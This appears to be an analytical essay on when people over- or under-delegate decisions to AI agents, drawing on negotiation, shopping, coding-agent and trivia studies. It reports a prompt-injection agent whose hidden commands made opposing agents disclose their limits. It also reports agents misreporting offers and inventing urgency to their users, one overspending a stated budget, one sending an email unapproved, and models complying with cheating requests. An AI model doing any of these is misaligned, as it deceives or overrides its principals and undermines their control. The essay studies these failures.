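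A forceful style thus has a similar drawback to a low price ceiling. Both can lower the price the buyer pays for the van if a deal is reached, while making a deal less likely. Judging them only by completed deals therefore overrates both.

The prompt with the best overall results did use limits, but it left the agent to work them out. It told the agent to analyse its role before bargaining, set an acceptable price range and decide when to walk away. The agent reached a deal in 81 percent of negotiations and ranked near the top in earnings and in the other side's satisfaction. Participants knew their agents would face unfamiliar situations, so a method for setting limits was more useful to them than a fixed number.

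Another successful agent used prompt injection. Its prompt contained hidden commands that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions, which makes written limits risky. If a van buyer tells her agent that it may pay up to 14,000 euros, a seller who extracts this number can demand exactly that. The buyer could protect herself by giving the agent a lower limit and requiring it to ask her before going higher, because the agent then wouldn't know the most she would pay.

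### A market without approval

In most of these competitions and experiments, the agents bargained over imaginary goods, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real ones. In December 2025, the company gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had its AI model Claude interview them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what negotiating style. Each person's answers became the instructions for their agent. The agents then negotiated with each other for a week without asking their principals for approval.

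In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants were broadly satisfied, most said they would take part again, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service. A wish for control did not stop them from giving up the final say over every purchase.

This is weak evidence about people in general. The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that makes the agent, and their budgets were small. They also couldn't choose a version of the market that required their approval, so nobody knows how many would have preferred one. An agent that handles several small sales also spares people many tedious messages, and they may have been willing to pay for that convenience rather than for better prices. Firms may delegate for a similar reason. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents for supplier deals (MIT Sloan, 2026).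 Vaccaro and colleagues note that Walmart has too many suppliers for people to negotiate with each one, so without agents it might not negotiate many of these contracts at all.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made little difference in Project Deal. Sellers who did so earned about $6 more per item sold, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had given in the interview. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining did not pay less. Anthropic notes some tension between this result and the findings of Imas and colleagues. The two may conflict less than they appear to, because Anthropic tested only the effect of an aggressive style, and the prices people included in their instructions did seem to matter.

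The model mattered more than the style. Anthropic secretly ran other versions of the market in which some participants had a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. Participants did not notice the difference and rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the weaker one's results. If people can't tell a good agent from a bad one by its results, they can't easily learn how much discretion to give it.

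One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had inferred his taste correctly but had no information about his possessions. Asking him for approval would have taken one message and would probably have prevented the purchase.

### Approval and spending limits

An agent can have more settings than "advise" and "act". Zhu and colleagues mention the programming tool Claude Code, which can plan first, ask before each edit, or edit automatically. A shopping agent could recommend a product, ask before paying, or pay on its own up to a limit. Zhu and colleagues note that general-purpose agents from OpenAI and Google already act without approval at each step. They propose a compromise in which the agent announces a deal and completes it unless the user objects within a set time.

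*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain with companies and individuals, gives the agent a threshold at which it may accept an offer automatically and a "reservation value" below which it must never accept. The agent can also ask its principal for instructions. In the van example, the buyer could let the agent pay up to 12,000 euros without asking and require approval for anything between 12,000 and 14,000.

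This mandate lets a buyer keep control without ruling out a higher price. If she sets a ceiling of 12,000 euros instead, she misses every van above that price, including those worth the money. With an approval range, she can still buy them. But she knows less about the market than the agent does, so she may reject good deals. She also has to answer the agent's questions, and if she answers slowly, the seller may find another buyer.

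People rarely mention wanting to approve an AI's work unless asked. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a survey of 289 American adults, respondents who wanted at least some automation described in their own words how the AI should perform the task. In about 66 percent of the usable answers, they asked for help or suggestions, and in 48 percent they asked the AI to do the task itself. They explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override what it did in only 8.8 percent. An answer could fall into more than one category.

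The low figure suggests that most people did not think first of explicit approval, but those who didn't ask for it would not necessarily give up the final say. The question was about how the AI should work, and a person who asks for suggestions probably assumes she will decide. Respondents were also more willing to automate communication and travel than health and professional tasks, so one approval setting for everything would suit few of them.

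A spending limit given only as an instruction protects the buyer only if the agent obeys it. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a simulated purchase in which a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone. The agent negotiated the usual price of about $1,000 down to $900 and bought the phone, leaving the buyer $400 over budget. A limit built into the payment system would have blocked the purchase.

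Approval may also affect how the agent negotiates. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight AI models. In some, another AI model played a user who could give guidance at the start, answer questions during the negotiation and refuse the final deal. In others, the agent received a written description of the user's preferences and then acted alone. Agents with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average.

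The kind of negotiation may explain why this seems to contradict the human filter. The gains were largest in simple bargaining over a price or a sum of money. In two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods, which are more like the chip game, a user made no significant difference. The simulated users may also have been less cautious than real people.

The gain disappeared when the simulated user replied only with stock phrases such as "I'll leave it to you", so the right to refuse a deal did not produce it alone. When the user conversed properly at the start and used such phrases only afterwards, the gain was 7.0 percent, about half of the full effect. A buyer might therefore gain more from explaining what she wants at the start than from approving the final deal without comment.

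The agents also sometimes misled their own users. In 14.3 percent of games, an agent misreported something, claimed to have done something it had not, or invented a reason to hurry. One agent told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. A buyer who approves a deal based on such a report has only formal control over the decision. She would be better protected if the system showed her the seller's actual offer next to the agent's summary.

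## When people hand over too much

Some people expect reluctance to delegate to give way to over-delegation as AI agents become familiar. A buyer who refuses to send an agent today, for example, may let it shop without her approval a year from now. For this shift to happen, people would have to hand over more with time, and more than they should. The second condition is much harder to establish, because it depends on how good the agent is and how valuable the person's own attention is.

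### Both errors in one buyer

Suppose a buyer uses an agent for many small purchases. For each deal, she can check the terms and decide herself, which takes time worth $0.50, or leave the deal to the agent. Unlike the agent in the van example, this one gets worse deals than she would, earning her less by 8 percent of the stake. She also values making the decision herself at 5 percent of the stake. These amounts are made up, although 5 percent is also the average premium in the lottery experiment.

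If she cared only about money and time, she would keep deals with stakes above $6.25, where 8 percent of the stake exceeds $0.50. Because she also values control, she keeps deals with stakes above $3.85, where 13 percent of the stake exceeds $0.50. If she wrongly believes the agent is as good as she is, control is her only reason to check, and she keeps only deals above $10.

| What the buyer believes and values | Keeps deals above | Error |
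|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs, no value on control | $6.25 | None |
| Correct beliefs, values control | $3.85 | Under-delegates from $3.85 to $6.25 |
| Thinks the agent is her equal, values control | $10 | Over-delegates from $6.25 to $10 |
| Thinks the agent is her equal, no value on control | Keeps none | Over-delegates everything above $6.25 |

The same buyer can keep too many decisions about clothes, where she judges the agent correctly, and hand over too many about electronics, where she overrates it. She can also move from the first error to the second as her opinion of the agent improves, even if her taste for control never changes.

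If she under-delegates by keeping a $5 deal, she loses 10 cents after counting her time, but she gets control that is worth 25 cents to her. If she over-delegates by handing over an $8 deal, she loses 14 cents and also gives up control worth 40 cents. She may be happy to accept the first loss in exchange for control, but the second comes from a false belief and leaves her worse off whether or not the value of control is counted.

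Her wish for control also protects her when she overrates the agent. If she thinks it earns 3 percent less than she does, when it actually earns 8 percent less, she keeps deals above $6.25, the same cutoff as in the benchmark. Her two departures from the benchmark cancel out, so an observer would see no error in her choices. Persuading her to give up her reluctance would then make her over-delegate.

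### Paying not to choose

Some people hand over decisions because they would rather not make them. Freundt and colleagues cite three earlier experiments in which some participants left choices between lotteries to a randomising device, even at a cost. In their own lottery experiment, 27.1 percent would pay not to choose. These participants over-delegate by the payoff definition, because they pay to avoid choosing between two lotteries they find equally good. As with under-delegation, this need not be a mistake if they value the relief of not choosing.

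However, choice aversion does not explain how someone reluctant to delegate becomes too willing to do so. Freundt and colleagues measured each participant's willingness to pay only once, and different participants would pay to choose and to avoid choosing.

A single person might hold both attitudes at the same time, keeping easier decisions and delegating harder ones. In the donation experiments of Hüholt and Szech, people who found the decision difficult delegated more often. Participants rated the difficulty after deciding whether to delegate, so some may have rated the decision as difficult in order to justify their choice. If difficulty does matter, a buyer might insist on choosing her own van and gladly let someone else choose her pension fund.

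### Handing over the blame

A delegate can also take some of the blame for a decision that turns out badly or looks selfish. A person who wants to share the blame may delegate even to an agent that will do worse than she would.

The donation experiments, with 5,639 participants in total, give this motive some support. In the larger study, those who delegated rated their own responsibility 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than those who decided for themselves, and the gap was 0.24 points wider when the delegate was an AI. Hüholt and Szech conclude that AI makes it easier to shift responsibility. But people who already felt little responsibility may have been more willing to delegate.

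The reasons participants in Karlsruhe gave don't suggest that blame explains why more of them delegated to the AI than to a person. Among those who delegated to the AI, 19 percent wrote that they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 44 percent of those who delegated to a person. Because many more people delegated to the AI, these percentages amount to 13 and 12 people, out of about 400 in each group. The motive may be more common than that, because "the AI would decide better" is a more respectable reason to give.

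If people want to avoid responsibility, they should delegate more when the consequences are real. Participants did delegate more to the AI when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical, but they delegated less to a person, which Hüholt and Szech had not expected. Participants may have been unwilling to trust a stranger with a real donation, even if they wanted to avoid responsibility.

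It is also unclear whether delegating to a machine reduces blame from others. Hüholt and Szech cite one experiment in which observers punished people less for a bad outcome when those people had delegated to a machine instead of a person. In another, observers gave people less credit for delegating to a machine.

### Cheating through an agent

People may also delegate to distance themselves from dishonest acts. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point they reported. An honest participant would earn about 35 cents, and one who always reported a six would earn 60.

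Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them and instructed it by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing a set of example reports for it to learn from, or setting a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

| How participants reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through a machine, with a rule for each roll | About 75% |
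| Through a machine, with example reports | About 50% |
| Through a machine, with a dial | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues conclude that vague instructions make it easier for people to accept their own cheating. A participant who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine, whereas one who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" knows she is asking for a false report.

In a second study, 801 participants could choose to delegate or report for themselves. Köbis and colleagues expected more of them to delegate when they could give vague instructions, but about half delegated whichever method of instruction they had to use. The chance to be vague changed what delegators asked for, but it doesn't seem to have been a reason to delegate.

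Later experiments compared written instructions for people and for AI models. In the die task, participants did not ask for significantly more cheating from an AI than from a person. In a task about declaring income, where the tax went to the Red Cross, they wanted the AI to declare 82.9 percent of their income and the human agent to declare 85.0 percent. The agents' compliance differed more than the instructions did. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating, compared with roughly 60 to 95 percent for AI models. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often.

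These results are a reason to worry about delegation, but they do not show that people delegate too much. The cheating cost the experimenters or the Red Cross money, while the principal earned more. She could have earned just as much by lying herself. The participants also did not become keener to delegate. After doing the task themselves and delegating it to both kinds of agent, 74 percent said they would rather do it themselves in future. They had tried delegating only briefly, but the task was dull, so they might have been glad to hand it over.

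### The effort of checking

An agent that asks permission for every step can wear its principal down. For a long time, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these requests, and about 25 percent of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests.

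An approval rate of 97 percent does not in itself show carelessness, since an attentive user would approve just as many if 97 percent of the actions were harmless. Users were also far more critical of larger decisions, rejecting 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval. The buyer in the illustration should behave in roughly the same way, checking the large deals but not the small ones.

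A test with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence that people stop reading permission requests. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the dangerous request came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more others.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. Anthropic also published the test to explain why it was replacing most approvals with an automated check, which gave it an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17 and 5 percent figures come from different people. If careful testers tended to see the command earlier, fatigue explains less of the fall from 17 to 5 percent than it appears to.

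Someone who approves an agent's proposals without reading them keeps formal authority but gives up real authority. She is worse off than if she had openly delegated, because she still spends time approving each one. She may also feel safer than she is.

Whether the buyer should stop checking depends on how many of the agent's mistakes she catches. The illustration assumed that checking a deal recovers the whole 8 percent. If she notices only a quarter of what the agent gets wrong, a check is worth 2 percent of the stake, which justifies checking only deals above $25. She should then hand over a $15 deal, unless she could catch the rest by reading more carefully in the same time. Fatigue also raises the size of deal worth checking. If a check costs her $1 instead of $0.50 by the end of a long evening, she should hand over every deal below $12.50, even if her checks still recover the full 8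 percent. People who check less as requests pile up may therefore be responding sensibly to a badly designed system.

### Regret after a good result

A buyer who wants fewer requests may still want some. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students carry out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read and write files and send messages. None had used a comparable agent before. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

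| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Writing and sending an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent each student's email without showing it to them first, and all 20 students objected. They regretted that the agent had acted without their approval, even though most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. People may not know where they want an agent to stop until it has gone past that point.

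High stakes alone did not make the students want control. Submitting the wrong file could have hurt their grade, but the agent only told them which file to submit, and they could check its answer before acting. The email went to somebody else, and the students couldn't take it back. The two tasks differed in several ways, so we can't tell from the study which difference mattered. The email also had the lowest success rating, so its quality may have contributed to the regret.

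Regret is a poor measure of over-delegation. A student may regret an email that worked, while a buyer who overrates her agent feels no regret about the $8 deals that lose her money. The students also could not choose whether to use the agent. Their answers are more useful as evidence about mandates. They were content to let the agent search, compare and plan, but after all five tasks they still strongly preferred to approve important actions, with an average rating of 4.60.

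### Trusting the agent after a run of good results

Twenty good purchases are weak evidence that an agent rarely makes serious mistakes, but they may convince a buyer that she no longer needs to watch it. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake either once in 50 deals or once in 200, and she considers both equally likely. The chance of twenty deals without a serious mistake is 67 percent at the higher rate and 90 percent at the lower one. After such a run, she should put the chance that her agent has the lower rate at only about 58 percent.

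Laboratory evidence shows that people can follow an AI too readily, but it doesn't show that a run of good results causes this. Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using reasoning questions whose obvious answer is often wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot, and the experimenters secretly controlled whether its answers were right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in the first experiment, participants who consulted the chatbot followed more than 90 percent of its correct answers and about 80 percent of its wrong ones. Participants answered about 46 percent of questions correctly without the chatbot, 71 percent when it was right and 31 percent when it was wrong. Wharton Executive Education (2026) adds that access to the chatbot made participants more confident, even though the chatbot was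 wrong about half the time.

Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But relying on the chatbot still improved accuracy on average. Access to it raised accuracy by 25 points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. If the chatbot is right half the time, accuracy averages 51 percent, 5 points more than without it, and access helps as long as it is right more than 37.5 percent of the time. Participants relied on it too much when they accepted wrong answers they could have rejected. When the chatbot was wrong, they missed about a third of the questions they would otherwise have got right.

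Participants with more trust in technology were more likely to surrender. This is a comparison between people, so it does not show that anyone came to trust technology too much through experience.

The trivia tournaments in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) come closer to the problem of the twenty good purchases, because teams had to judge their AI teammates as they played. The 23 experienced players formed nine teams, and each team picked two AI systems for each game. In one part of the game, an AI could answer a question without consulting its human teammates. A correct answer earned 10 points, while a wrong one could lose 5 and barred the whole team from answering. The humans could mute an AI between questions, which silenced it in this part for the rest of the game.

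Gor and colleagues compared when teams muted an AI with the best possible moment to do so, calculated with full knowledge of the questions and the AI's answers. Teams muted too late (over-delegation) in 73 percent of cases, too early (under-delegation) in 18 percent and at the best moment in 9 percent. Late muting was usually a small error, but teams that muted too early did so almost ten questions too soon on average.

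Much of the late muting was probably reasonable, though. A team can't know that an AI will do badly before it has answered anything, so even a perfect judge of the evidence would often mute it later than someone who had seen the answers in advance. The AI also stayed active unless the team intervened, which makes late muting more likely. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving the AIs active throughout, and they captured 79 percent of the largest possible gain.

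In another part of the game, the humans gave their own answer first, then saw the AIs' suggestions and settled on a final answer. Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.7 percent of their opportunities to adopt a correct suggestion, and let the AI mislead them in 1.5 percent. When the humans had no answer or felt unsure, they took an AI's answer 96 percent of the time, which was right in 73 percent of these cases. Relying this heavily on the AIs was mostly justified, because the humans had little to lose.

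Some strong teams relied on the AI too little and some weak teams too much, so an average over all teams hides these opposite errors. Teams improved with practice and did not become more gullible. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right answer 27 percent of the time at first and 75 percent later. But the sessions lasted only about two hours, and Gor and colleagues note that people might become overconfident in an AI over a longer period.

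### Losing the skill to check

People who stop making a certain kind of decision may lose the ability to make it well. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies ways that people's dealings with agents can fail, including that depending on an agent may weaken the user's competence. Hüholt and Szech cite philosophers who fear the same for moral judgment. Neither source measures how often this happens.

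The trivia players improved, which is evidence against a rapid loss of skill, but they answered every question themselves before they saw the AI's answer. A buyer who delegates completely doesn't get that practice.

If skill does fade, over-delegation becomes hard to recognise from someone's current choices. Suppose the buyer's deals are worth $10 each. While she earns 8 percent more than the agent, checking a deal gains her $0.80 and costs $0.50, so she is 30 cents better off deciding herself. Now suppose she delegates for a year and her advantage shrinks to 4 percent. Checking a deal then gains her only $0.40, less than it costs. Delegating is now correct given the skill she has left, but she loses 30 cents on every deal compared with staying in practice.

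The same calculation can favour giving up the skill. Practice takes time, and if the agent is about to become better than she ever was, keeping her skill up for a few cents per deal may not be worth the effort.

### What experienced users do

More experienced Claude Code users delegate more to the agent, but they also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns (the work it does between starting and stopping), while more experienced users did so in about 9 percent.

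Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, watching the agent and stepping in when needed instead of approving each action. Their interruptions suggest that they are still paying attention. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input, and an agent that works longer without stopping gives them more time to interrupt it. Only some interruptions correct the agent. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17 percent of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

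These figures show that users delegated more, but not that they delegated too much, because nobody knows what they would have gained by approving each action. Some of the increase may correct earlier under-delegation, since the default settings made new users approve everything whether they wanted to or not. Results inside Anthropic fit this explanation. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

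When an agent improves, a person can delegate much more and still keep too many decisions. Suppose the agent in the illustration came to earn only 2 percent less than the buyer. Counting only money and time, the buyer should then keep only deals above $25. If she had correct beliefs and the same taste for control, she would keep all deals above $7.14. Her limit would have nearly doubled from $3.85, but she would still keep deals between $7.14 and $25 that, by that standard, she should delegate.

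The figures on experience also don't show that individual users changed. They cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been comfortable with automatic approval from the start, and people who disliked working this way may have left before gaining much experience.

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), a report on how people use Claude, found a different pattern in chat data. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to work through a task with Claude in several rounds, and much less likely to hand over a task completely. Anthropic warns that early adopters may differ from later ones, and that people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude.

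Yet an earlier *Anthropic Economic Index report* found that the share of conversations in which users delegated complete tasks had risen from 27 to 39 percent. This is compatible with experienced users delegating less than others at any given time, because total delegation can rise when newcomers delegate more or when better models lead everyone to delegate more. A general shift from delegating too little to delegating too much would not obviously explain why experienced users of the coding agent give it more autonomy while experienced users of the chatbot give it less.

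Experiments that followed the same people over time have been short. Even in the 50-round card game, delegation stopped rising about halfway through. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* calls for longitudinal studies of whether people keep the same limits on AI after it has succeeded or failed for them.

Such a study could follow the same users from their tenth session to their 750th. At each stage, researchers would show them a random sample of the actions they had let through and ask which ones they would have stopped. If the harm from those actions outweighed the value of the time saved by not checking, the users were over-delegating. If that gap grew with experience, the prediction would be right. The researchers would also have to record each user's settings, because in August 2026 Anthropic began replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default in Claude Code. A user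 whose agent runs without asking her may now never have changed the settings.
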